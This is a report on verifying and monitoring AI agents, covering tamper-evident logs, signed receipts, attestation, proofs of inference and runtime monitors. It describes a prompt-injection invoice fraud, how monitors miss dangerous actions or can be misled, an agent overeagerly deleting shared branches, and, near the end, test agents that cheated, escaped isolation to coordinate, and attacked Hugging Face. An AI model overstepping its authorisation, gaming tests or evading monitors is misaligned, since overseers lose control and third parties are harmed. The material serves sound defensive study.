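Careful reading is a less reliable way to detect changes to a log than comparing it with a second log. One of the better AI examiners detected 49% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 5% of the originals. Human readers, by majority vote, detected 37% of the altered records and wrongly suspected 10% of the originals. Yet none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it.

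### Why signing one's own entries cannot prove completeness

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, cites the 28-case test and proves that stronger signatures would not have helped. The proof concerns claims that every action followed a policy, such as a firm's claim that a person approved every email its agent sent. The firm writes and signs the agent's log, and the proof assumes that the firm may leave actions out but never invents any. An auditor must answer "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable", and the first two answers must never be wrong.

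1. Imagine a month in which the agent sent two approved emails and logged both. The claim is true.
2. Now imagine the same month with a third email, which nobody approved and the agent left out of the log. The claim is false.
3. The log has the same two entries in both cases. Its signatures, its hash chain and any checkpoint that an outsider holds are therefore also the same.
4. An auditor who sees only these records must give the same answer in both cases. "Supported" would be wrong in the second, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.
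5. The auditor can only answer "undecidable".

The same argument works for any month, because the agent could always have sent one more email without logging it, so even an honest firm can't prove its claim this way. The argument fails only if some record outside the firm's control would have shown the extra email.

Disproving the claim requires much less evidence. If the records establish that the agent sent one email, and a complete, independent list of approvals contains none for it, the claim is false even if other records are missing.

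The assumption that the firm never invents log entries is optimistic, since Dai and colleagues easily made a harness invent them. Dropping the assumption doesn't weaken the impossibility result, because a firm that can also invent entries is even harder to check. But it does affect disproof, because an auditor whose log may contain invented actions needs outside evidence that the disputed email was really sent.

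### One claim about an agent's emails

In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its document agent sends. An auditor can't test this claim as it stands because it doesn't specify a period or define approval. Zhao therefore requires four things to be specified before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

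The revised claim covers every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March. A signed-in person must have approved the recipient and the attachment's fingerprint beforehand. One approval may cover several documents for the same recipient. The auditor has three records: the agent's own signed log, the approvals on the firm's authorisation server, and the deliveries that the mail gateway recorded. Zhao considers five situations:

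| Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which include an approval step | Undecidable, since settings don't show what the agent sent |
| All three records agree on an email's recipient and attachment | This email complied |
| The gateway delivered an email to a press address. The agent's chat window recorded a confirmation, but the server has no approval | The email broke the policy, and the claim is false if the server's list is complete |
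| An email has no approval on record, but the firm lost the server's log for that hour | Undecidable for this email |
| The gateway shows four emails and the agent's valid signed log shows three | Undecidable for the fourth email |

In the third situation, the confirmation doesn't count because the agent's own software recorded it and the policy requires an approval on the server. Even a proper approval wouldn't show that the person had read the attachment.

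In the last situation, nobody would know about the fourth email without the gateway's independent record. But that record shows only which account sent the email, and a person may have used the same account. To settle whether the agent or a person sent it, the gateway would also have to record which program connected to it. Zhao's example illustrates the reasoning, but nobody has tested how well auditors reach verdicts with this method.

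### Who should write the record

The harness, a gateway and the service that receives a call each see a different part of what an agent does.

| Writer | What it can record | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | Every tool call it handles, including local commands | Whatever a bug, an intruder or the operator leaves out |
| Gateway | Every call that passes through it | Actions that take another route |
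| Receiving service | The calls it received and what it did with them | Local commands and calls to other services |

All three could record the payment of invoice 88, and an auditor could compare the records. Deleting a folder on the agent's own machine involves no outside service, so only the harness or other software on that machine can record it. A gateway is independent of the agent but often belongs to the company that runs the agent. In that case, it helps against a faulty or hijacked agent but not against a dishonest company. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) argues more generally that an audit log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator.

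### Receipts from the agent's side

A receipt is a signed record of one action. *Verifiability-First Agents* (Gupta, 2025) places a layer of software between the agent and its tools. For each tool call, this layer produces a receipt with an identifier, the tool's name, hashes of the input and the result, the time and a signature. Other programs, some of them small language models, then compare the receipts with a list of what the agent may do.

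The layer rejects attempts to bypass it. Gupta concludes that the agent can't act undetected, but this holds only if the agent has no other way to reach its tools. The signing program also runs as a local service on the operator's side, so an operator could forge or suppress receipts.

Gupta reports that the whole system added less than 6.5% to running time in 150 test episodes. The other results are hard to rely on because the paper's text and table disagree. The text gives a false positive rate below 7% and a response time of about six seconds after detection, while the table gives 9% and 9.2 seconds.

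### Receipts from the receiving service

Figuera (2026), in *Notarized Agents*, has the receiving service sign instead, much as a shop and not its customer issues a receipt. In the proposed protocol, Sello, a payment would work as follows:

1. The agent sends the bank the payment request with an access token, a signed digital pass. The token contains a public encryption key that belongs to the agent's owner.
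2. The bank checks the token and makes or refuses the payment.
3. The bank writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the request and the response, the outcome and the time.
4. It encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it with the bank's own key, and sends it to a public transparency log.
5. The owner later searches the log for receipts that belong to the token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

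The agent and its operator don't have the bank's key, so they can't forge or alter a receipt. Like a tag from the harness, the receipt doesn't show that a language model wrote the request.

A signed receipt takes up 467 bytes, whatever the size of the action. On a laptop, creating one took a median of 0.45 milliseconds and checking one took 0.28 milliseconds, so an owner could check 100,000 receipts in about half a minute. These times exclude sending receipts over a network. A service can send a receipt after answering the agent, but a crash in between might lose the receipt, as in Shaw's control.

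Receipts don't guarantee a complete record of an agent's actions. An agent that acts only on its own machine produces none, and a bank that colludes with the operator can issue false ones or none. The transparency log might also return only ten of an owner's twenty receipts, and all ten would be valid. Figuera suggests that owners search several logs or download a whole log, or that logs sign a statement that their results are complete. The first version of Sello does not include such a statement.

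The greatest practical obstacle is that no service issues Sello receipts, as Figuera acknowledges. Services would have to do extra work that mainly benefits other people's customers. Figuera thinks this could change if a law required receipts, payment systems made them a condition of settlement, or customers were willing to pay more for them.

### Draft standards for audit records

Receipts from different services are useful only if an auditor can match them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has received several proposals for a common format. None is a standard yet; they are Internet-Drafts, which anyone may submit and which expire after six months unless their authors renew them.

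*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the broadest design. The user's software, the agent and the receiving service each write their own records, and a shared identifier links them. The records cover conversations, actions, delegation of authority between agents, and changes in permissions. A transparency log can confirm when a record existed. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the design can't deal with a service that refuses to keep records, or with collusion among everyone involved. The current version, dated 7 September 2026, expires on 11 March 2027.

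In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF in May for a session on forming a working group. According to Shaw, the effort had not yet become a working group in late November.

Other drafts address specific weaknesses. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) defines a hash-chained log with optional signatures. By November the draft had reached version 11, which, according to Shaw, requires a record before any high-risk action and adds signed statements of completeness. Such a statement makes someone answerable for gaps in the log, but Zhao's argument implies that it can't prove there are no gaps. *Decision Records* (2026) would log decisions as well as actions, because a log that starts with the action leaves out permissions that never lead to an action. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the operator writes the records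 and an independent custodian runs the transparency service. That version of the draft expired on 15 October.

An IETF working group has adopted a related draft, AIMS, on agents' identities and permissions. Zhao reports that AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but its minimum fields leave out details such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum by recording that the agent made a payment, without the amount or the payee.

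### Logging under the AI Act

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Providers and deployers must keep the logs for at least six months. The logging duty can cover tool calls and one-word verdicts because, unlike the duty to mark AI-generated text, it doesn't depend on whether a person will read the output.

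The duty does not apply yet. It was due to start in August 2026, the date still given in the first version of Sharif's draft, but the EU postponed it in July. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products in Annex I, such as machinery and medical devices. Many agents will fall into neither group.

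Article 12 also doesn't specify who must write the log or which records would settle a disputed claim. *Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence*, a community post on the European Commission's Futurium platform, argues that most agent logs are of little use to regulators, who can read them but can't test them. More detailed standards are pending. According to Zhao, in September 2026 an international standard on AI logging was at the final-draft stage and a European one was awaiting approval.

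### Privacy, stolen keys and copied outputs

A complete log of an agent's actions may contain customers' names, private messages and business secrets. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend that public logs hold only hashes, with the contents stored elsewhere under access controls. Hashes protect long documents well but give little protection to outputs that are easy to guess. Anyone can hash "safe" and "unsafe" and see which one matches, and a computer can try every payment amount up to €10,000 in about a second. The usual remedy is to add a secret random number to the content before hashing it. Sello avoids the problem by putting the hashes inside the encrypted receipt.

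Even with encryption, anyone who reads the public log can see which service signed each Sello receipt and which receipts belong to the same token. They can therefore work out how often an agent used a particular bank. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using a different identifier for each service, but an auditor then needs a way to link the identifiers.

People may also have a legal right to have their data erased, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. *aiAuthZ* calculates its hash chain from fingerprints of the contents instead of the contents themselves, so the operator can erase an old message and the chain still verifies and shows what the system decided.

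A thief who steals a signing key can produce false records that pass every check. Special hardware can make keys harder to steal, but services also need a way to limit the damage. In Sello, a service that discovers a theft publishes a time from which its key is no longer valid. The owner compares this with the time the transparency log received each receipt, because a thief could write any date into the receipt itself. If a thief steals a bank's key on Monday and the bank revokes it from Thursday, receipts logged from Thursday on fail, but all those logged earlier still pass, including the thief's. Revoking the key from Monday would invalidate the false receipts, but also the bank's genuine ones from those days.

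Signed records also don't travel with a copied output, as a watermark would. If an employee copies an agent's script to another server, an investigator could hash the script and search for the same hash in the original log, but would have to know which log to search, and a single changed character would prevent a match. *Agent Record* proposes a signed file of an agent's history that anyone can check offline, but someone would have to pass that file on with the script.

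This matters less for payments, deletions and permission changes, because each takes effect in one place, where a service or machine can keep its own record. The outputs people copy most are reports, emails and long programs, which can often carry a watermark as well.

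## Attesting which model, program or machine acted

A signature on a log entry shows only that someone used a certain key. Attestation is evidence of which program was running, on which machine, or which model produced the output. Even a complete and accurate log can record a payment without showing which program or model chose it. Attestation doesn't replace the log, though, because an attested program can make a payment that nobody logs.

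"Which agent acted" can also mean several things. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model (the trained weights), the agent (a model with particular instructions and tools), the workload (one running copy of the program) and the authority a person or company has delegated to it. One agent may run as thousands of workloads at once, each lasting a few seconds. Evidence about one of these reveals little about the others.

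### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment runs a program in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read or change. Intel, AMD and Amazon offer versions for cloud servers. Remote attestation lets an outside service check what such an environment is running:

1. When the program starts, the hardware calculates a hash of its code, known as the measurement.
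2. The program creates a key pair and keeps the private key inside the environment.
3. The service sends a fresh random number, so that nobody can answer with an old report.
4. The hardware signs a report containing the measurement, the random number and the program's public key. A certificate from the manufacturer or cloud company vouches for the hardware's own signing key.
5. The service checks the certificate and the signature, and compares the measurement with the one it expects.

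After that, the service has good reason to believe that anything signed with the program's key came from that program.

Attestation would help with logs that a harness writes about itself. The version of aider that Dai and colleagues altered to write false records would have had a different measurement, so a service that checks for the original program would have rejected it. But SWE-agent dropped some of the model's replies because of a flaw in its normal code. An attested copy would drop them too, so someone still has to examine the program.

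The measurement covers only what the hardware hashed. If the harness sends its prompts to a model on another company's servers, the report identifies the harness but not the model. The model is covered only if it also runs inside a protected environment, which requires particular GPUs. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that this requirement excludes Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips.

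The service also needs to know which hash to expect for the weights. Operators often quantize a model (store its weights with fewer bits), and the developer's signature on the original weights doesn't cover the new file. An auditor could check the new file by repeating the conversion and comparing hashes. But llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on ordinary computers, can by default produce slightly different files on different platforms, according to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026). A compiler setting removes the differences on the platforms tested. The paper recommends making that setting the default and having whoever quantizes a model sign a list of the exact inputs.

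Attestation depends on the chip maker's keys and firmware. Researchers have broken several generations of trusted hardware. Some attacks run a program on the same machine and infer secrets from timing or power use, while others attach equipment to the server's memory. An attacker who extracts the key that signs attestation reports can forge them. Manufacturers have generally responded to software attacks with updates, but have said that their products were not designed to withstand physical attacks. This exclusion is serious when the suspect operates the server in its own building.

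The cost is modest compared with that of a cryptographic proof, because the machine still runs the model only once.

### Proofs that a model produced an output

A proof of inference shows mathematically which model produced an output, without requiring trust in hardware. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short string that fixes the model's weights. For each response, it then computes a proof that those weights, applied to this prompt, give this output. Anyone can check the proof without having the weights. A proof that also reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) gives two reasons to want proofs of inference: a routing service may secretly substitute a cheaper model, and an attacker may tamper with the output on its way to the user.

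Such proofs used to be practical only for small models. In a comparison in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), zkLLM, a system from 2024, took 388 seconds to prove one run of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Two systems from November 2026 handle much larger models. Anthropic and its academic partners built one of them, FlashProve, and *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports the resources it needs. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) presents the other and compares the two.

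| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 4 Maverick: 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B: 32 billion parameters |
| Cost compared with running the model | 72 times, or 94 under the heaviest load | 41 to 50 times |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 21 seconds on one processor thread | 19 seconds on one processor core |
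| Output covered | One token by default | Every token, including the random draws |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |

The overhead multiples for FlashProve and Sable have different baselines. FlashProve is compared with a fast, commercial-style eight-GPU setup, and Sable with Solberg's own software for running the model. Sable suits open models, because about 20,000 of its proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

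Both systems produce proofs for a version of the model that calculates only with whole numbers. Ordinary models use floating-point arithmetic, where rounding depends on the order of the additions, so the same input doesn't always give exactly the same result. Converting a model changes some of its output. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B had a different most likely token from the original at 14% of positions in a test text. The converted Qwen3 models still scored within two percentage points of the originals on tests of knowledge and arithmetic. A provider therefore has to serve customers the whole-number version. Song objects that an honest provider that serves the usual version will sometimes be unable to prove that a genuine response came from its model.

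Length is a bigger obstacle for agents. The coding agents that Zhu and colleagues studied read more than 100,000 tokens in a typical step. At FlashProve's speed of 110 tokens a second, proving one such step would take at least 15 minutes, even if the system could handle the length. A reviewer's verdict suits FlashProve much better. If the reviewer reads 1,000 tokens and its answer is a single token, always the most likely one, the default proof covers exactly what is in dispute and takes about nine seconds of GPU time.

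Song's own system, FlashProve-Next, does not change the floating-point model. It records values while the model runs, commits to them, and later proves that a random sample of the calculations is correct to within rounding error. Proving a response from Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, took 450 seconds of GPU time. The sampling detects a provider that uses a cheaper model throughout, but at the default settings a provider could replace just under half of the tokens in every response and still pass. Changing the recipient in a 50-token payment call would require replacing only a few. Lowering the share of tokens that can be replaced undetected to 10% would make the proof take about 6.6 times as much computation, and a provider could still change four tokens in that call.

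Even a complete proof connects an output only to a model and a prompt. Suppose an employee deletes the company's backups by hand. The employee could then ask an open model to repeat the deletion command and obtain a valid proof that the model wrote it. An investigator would need to see the prompt and find other evidence that the command on the server came from that run of the model.

### Recomputing the output

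An investigator who has the weights, the exact input and the settings can also run the model again and compare the outputs. This check is useful because the same open model can behave differently depending on which company serves it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an evaluation of companies that serve the open model Kimi K2, in which some reached only 61% to 72% similarity to a reference version in their tool-calling statistics.

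Rounding differences make exact comparison difficult. Hosted models are not deterministic in practice even at temperature zero, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, 1,000 runs of the same prompt at that setting gave 80 different outputs. Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this:

1. The provider and the verifier agree on a seed for the random numbers.
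2. At each step, the provider adds T·g_i to the logit of every token i, where T is the temperature and g_i is a random number derived from the seed. It picks the token with the highest total. This is Aaronson's watermarking rule in another form.
3. The verifier feeds the prompt and the finished output through its own copy of the model in one pass and recalculates the totals.
4. For each token, the score is the verifier's highest total minus the total of the token the provider chose. If they agree, the score is zero.
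5. The verifier averages the scores and compares the result with scores from honest runs on various machines.

Token-DiFR requires no extra work from the provider, and the verifier's single pass is typically several times faster than generating the text. In tests with three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. The method needed 300 tokens to detect almost perfectly that a provider had quantized the weights to 4 bits, and 1,000 to 5,000 to detect subtler changes. Exact reproduction may also be possible. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of four types of Nvidia GPU without modifying the serving software. For this, the verifier has to know the hardware, the software versions and how many requests the server was processing together.

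Customers of closed models can't do any of this because they lack the weights, the hidden instructions and the seed. The provider or an auditor with inside access could.

Recomputation works best on outputs that cannot carry a watermark. At temperature zero there is no random sampling, so a keyed-randomness watermark is impossible, but the verifier also needs no seed to repeat the computation. A one-word verdict with a probability of 99.9% should come out the same on nearly every machine. If the logged verdict is "safe" but the model almost always answers "unsafe" when given the recorded input, then the log, the input or the claim about which model ran is probably false.

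A match is much weaker evidence, because another model may well give the same answer. *VeriLLM* (2025), a design for checking models run on strangers' computers, likewise catches a smaller model's forged output unless it exactly matches the true one. Suppose a recomputed verdict matches the original 99% of the time if the claimed model produced the original, and 95% of the time if a cheaper model did. An auditor who starts out undecided would be 51% sure of the claimed model after a match, and 83% sure of the cheaper one after a mismatch. Many verdicts together are more informative. If the auditor flags a provider at four or more mismatches in 100 verdicts, the test catches the cheaper model 74% of the time and wrongly flags an honest provider 2% of the time.

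A second method, Activation-DiFR, gets more evidence from each token by using the model's internal values. The provider saves a compressed copy of these values, and the verifier compares it with values it computes itself. This detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens, because the internal values differ even when the output text is the same. But a provider can write any text, run the right model over it and save genuine values, a limit that *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) also notes. For a short verdict, an auditor could combine the two checks. The saved values would show that someone ran the right model on the input, and recomputing the answer would show that the model gives that verdict for that input.

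### A secret test of the provider's model

Verifiers can avoid rerunning a large model if a trusted party prepares a cheaper test. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *SVIP*, designed one for online markets where strangers rent out computing power. The test uses hidden states, the internal numbers a model computes as it reads a prompt:

1. The platform that runs the market trains small networks to recognise one model's hidden states.
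2. It gives the user a secret, and gives the provider only an encoded form of it.
3. The provider runs the model on the prompt, combines the hidden states with the encoded secret, and returns a compressed result of about 4 KB with the answer.
4. The user's software calculates from the prompt and the secret what the result should lead to, and accepts it if the difference is small.

Sun and colleagues tested five open models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. An honest provider failed the test on fewer than 5% of prompts, and a provider that used a smaller model passed on fewer than 3%. Using thirty prompts reduces both error rates to below 1 in 100,000. Each check took less than a hundredth of a second.

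If there were no secret, a provider could fabricate a passing result 99.9% of the time without running any model. Even with the secret, a cheating provider can still collect honest results and train a small network to imitate them. The platform, which users have to trust throughout, therefore has to change the secret after every 400 to 600 prompts and retrain the whole system after roughly 100 million. Retraining takes less than an hour and a half on one GPU.

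The hidden states come from the prompt alone, so SVIP works as well for a one-word verdict as for an essay, but it gives no evidence about the verdict itself. A provider could run the right model on the prompt, pass the test and return a different answer. It might do this to get a dangerous action approved, even though it would save hardly any money, since processing the prompt is most of the computation when the answer is one word.

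### Agent identities and signed web requests

A bank that receives a payment request usually gets a credential with it, rather than a proof of inference or a report from a chip. In a survey that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 22% of organisations treated agents as separate identities, and 46% ran them on shared API keys, which are passwords for programs. A shared key doesn't identify which of its holders acted.

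SPIFFE and OAuth provide better credentials for different parts of the problem. SPIFFE is a standard for identifying programs in data centres. An issuing service checks properties of a running program and gives it a short-lived certificate. OAuth, the system behind many "sign in with" buttons, issues tokens that show what a person has allowed a program to do. Otsuka and colleagues find that OAuth handles one step of delegation well, but not a chain in which one agent passes a task to another. They also warn that a credential identifying an agent cannot guarantee how it will behave.

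An agent's software can also sign each web request separately. It signs selected parts of the request, such as the address, the time and a hash of the content, and adds the signature to the request's headers. The receiving service then checks the signature with the operator's published key. The IETF has standardised a format for this, HTTP Message Signatures. If the software signs only the address and the time, someone who intercepts the request can change its content, such as the amount of a payment, without invalidating the signature. The overhead should be small, as it is for Figuera's signed receipts.

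The signature works even for a click on a website, but it identifies only whoever controls the key, who may be a person at the same company or someone who stole it.

### Keys that cannot leave the machine

Theft of agents' credentials is common. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, describes an attack in 2025 in which malicious software packages collected 2,349 credentials from 1,079 developers' machines. Passkeys protect people against this by keeping a separate private key for each website in secure hardware, but a person has to confirm every use. Ganesan adapts the idea for agents:

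1. Secure hardware creates a key pair for one agent and one service.
2. A person uses their own passkey to sign a mandate, which lists the actions the agent may take at that service, those that need fresh approval, and an expiry date.
3. When the agent wants to act, the harness takes the service's address from the live connection. The model can't choose the address, so a fake website can't obtain a signature meant for the real one.
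4. A separate program, the authenticator, checks the request against the mandate and has the hardware sign it. If the action needs approval, the authenticator first sends a summary to the person's phone.
5. The service checks the signature, the address, the mandate and any approval. It also checks a counter that rises with every use and would expose a copied key. Then it issues a short-lived access token.

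The service also receives a rating, from 0 to 3, of how well the machine protects the key. Level 0 is an ordinary software key, and level 1 is a key store without separate hardware. At level 2, the key is in a security chip, as on most laptops that would use the system. Level 3 requires a trusted execution environment that also isolates the agent's code. At level 2, malicious software can't copy the key but might try to get the chip to sign something. The authenticator signs only for programs it started itself, but someone with administrator rights can defeat this check.

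The authenticator can directly observe only actions that need its signature. Editing a file, deleting a local folder or running a program on the same machine needs no credential. The harness can report such actions, and the authenticator's hash-chained record labels them as the harness's own reports. An attested harness would therefore give better evidence of a local deletion than this system would.

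Ganesan has not yet built the system, so nobody has measured its speed or how carefully people would read the approval requests.

### A payment request that passes every check

Suppose a bank has adopted Ganesan's design. An agent on a company laptop, at level 2, sends the bank a request to pay €250 to NL-4471 for invoice 88. The mandate allows payments of up to €500 without new approval, and every check succeeds.

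| What the bank has established | What it still doesn't know |
|---|---|
| The request carries a signature from the key that the company registered for this agent | Which model chose the payment, or whether someone with administrator rights misused the authenticator |
| An employee signed a mandate that allows such payments | Whether the employee would want this one |
| The request is new and meant for this bank | Whether the agent has already paid the invoice through another bank |
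| Nobody has changed the amount or recipient since the signature | Whether they match the invoice, and whether the invoice is genuine |

The bank also can't tell whether the agent was manipulated by text it read. A fraudster might hide a sentence in the invoice giving a different account number. The agent would then request a payment to the fraudster, and every check would still succeed. Ganesan acknowledges that a manipulated agent can still misuse the services its mandate permits.

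Stronger attestation wouldn't help the bank. A level 3 report would show that the right software was running when it read the fraudulent invoice. A proof of inference would show that the right model wrote the payment call when given that invoice, but not that the invoice was genuine. Song explicitly says the proof doesn't cover whether what an agent's tools return is true. A mandate that listed approved recipients would stop the payment, and so might an employee who compared the account number with an earlier invoice before approving the payment.

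After the loss, recomputation can help an investigator find the cause. If the log contains the agent's exact input, the investigator can run the same model on it with and without the hidden sentence. If the agent pays the fraudster only when the sentence is included, and repeated runs agree, the sentence almost certainly caused the payment.

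## Monitoring agents as they act

A runtime monitor might have prevented the invoice fraud. Such a monitor is a rule, a program or another model that checks whether an agent's actions are acceptable. Some block an action before it takes effect, while others alert staff later. A signature or an attestation report can help show where a payment request came from, but neither can stop the payment. A monitor can also block a command that has only one possible wording because, unlike a statistical watermark, it doesn't rely on a choice between wordings.

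### A command to delete shared branches

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used to ask the user for permission before it ran most commands. Since August 2026, most new sessions on individual and team plans have started in auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on a program). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the branches on the local machine.

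In auto mode, the command would go through the following steps:

1. The software checks it against a list of tools that can't change anything, such as file searches, and against commands the user has allowed in advance. The deletion is on neither list.
2. The software also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them later. The deletion affects a server, so it needs further review.
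3. A second language model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It answers with a single token, "yes" to block or "no" to allow, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the answer is "yes", the model considers the same material again and reasons before it decides. The user never mentioned the server, so it should block the deletion.
5. The agent receives the refusal with a reason. It can then try something safer, such as deleting only the local branches, or ask the user.
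6. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in one session, the software stops the agent and asks the user to decide.

The fixed rules in the first two steps are fast and predictable, but they can't account for what the user wanted. Some users also write rules that are too broad, such as allowing every command that begins with "python", although a Python program can delete branches too. Auto mode ignores such broad permissions.

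The reviewing model can consider the user's intention, so it could allow the same deletion if the user had asked for it by name. It isn't given the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous, or the results of tool calls, which might contain an attacker's instructions. In the invoice fraud, however, the reviewer would receive a request to pay invoice 88 and a payment of €250, but not the invoice itself, so it couldn't detect that the account number came from a hidden sentence. Catching this fraud would depend mainly on a separate program that scans what the agent reads and warns the agent about suspicious instructions.

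OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar reviewer called Auto-review. Codex runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can edit certain files and run local commands. The reviewer checks only actions that would cross the sandbox's boundary. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and ran without review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After those refusals, the agent found a safer alternative in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three. With manual approval, users would have had to answer all 720 requests.

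### How many dangerous actions monitors catch

People approve most permission requests without much thought, as an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) shows. The company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. In each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

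Adding a human check to auto mode would have made little difference. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of the 116 that it allowed.

The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, which may have made them careless. But users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests in real work too. They reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, perhaps because plans come up less often or give them more to disagree with.

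The next table compares this experiment with the two companies' other tests. An action is "overeager" if the agent is trying to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

| Monitor | Test | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, first stage only | 52 real overeager actions | 93.4% | 8.5% |
| Auto mode, both stages | The same 52 actions | 83% | 0.4% |
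| Auto mode, both stages | 1,000 artificial data leaks | 94.3% | 0.4% |
| Auto mode, later version | Commands shown to 1,053 testers | 89% | Not reported |
| Human testers | The same commands | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Auto-review | Artificial overeager actions | 90.3% | 0.9% of reviewed requests |
| Auto-review | Artificial attacks through text the agent reads | 99.3% | 0.9% of reviewed requests |

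Anthropic measured auto mode's false alarms on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' work. OpenAI's figure is the share of requests that users had approved but Auto-review refused. Some of those refusals may have been correct, because users also approve dangerous commands.

Auto mode's lowest detection rate comes from its most realistic test, which used 52 actions that agents at Anthropic had actually attempted and that an employee had refused or someone had later flagged. With so few cases, the true share of misses could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who said "clean up the PR" had not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite a shared project's history.

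Outside companies have also tested auto mode. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Auto mode missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. It also improved on a set of attacks that Anthropic never saw.

Trajectory Labs tested 72 scenarios in which a web page or file contained hidden instructions, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is weak evidence that the monitor works, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without the monitor. The benefit of a reviewer is clearer for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where Auto-review reduced the share of successful attacks from 19% to 5.8%. Anthropic commissioned the test, and OpenAI has since released a new version of Auto-review.

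Neither company reports how many dangerous commands its fixed rules would stop without a reviewing model, so these tests can't show how much the model adds. Neither reports how many seconds the review takes, either. Auto mode's first stage is fast because it writes only one token, but it wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions, about one in twelve, and these have to wait for the slower second stage.

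Testers have misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have refused, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that it doesn't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions.

### False alarms across a million actions

Suppose that agents take a million actions, of which 100 are dangerous, and that auto mode performs as it did on Anthropic's real traffic.

| | First stage only | Both stages |
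|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 85,000 | 4,000 |
| Dangerous actions caught | 93 | 83 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 0.1% | 2% |

The second stage avoids 81,000 false alarms but misses ten more dangerous actions. Whether 4,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on how they are handled. In auto mode, the agent usually has to make one more attempt after a false alarm. If an employee had to spend ten minutes on each one, all 4,000 would take about 670 hours.

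False alarms also make it hard to tell from the number of refusals whether a monitor is useful. They alone could explain why about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto contain at least one refusal, a figure Anthropic presents as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work". Zhu and colleagues found a median of 25 tool calls per session among coding agents. In a session of that length, a false alarm rate of 0.4% per call would produce at least one refusal 9.5% of the time, if errors are independent.

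At the rates in OpenAI's sample, Auto-review would refuse about 700 of a million actions. Even if every refusal were a mistake, that would be far fewer than 4,000, mainly because only 72,000 of the million would reach Auto-review.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can exploit a given weakness in a program. Some of its tasks were impossible by mistake, and many agents given those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a server that supplied them with software packages. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test's scoring worked.

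OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research organisation Redwood Research to investigate. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) relies on two main records:

- a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files
- about 1,300 transcripts, each of which contains one agent's actions and reasoning, often millions of tokens long

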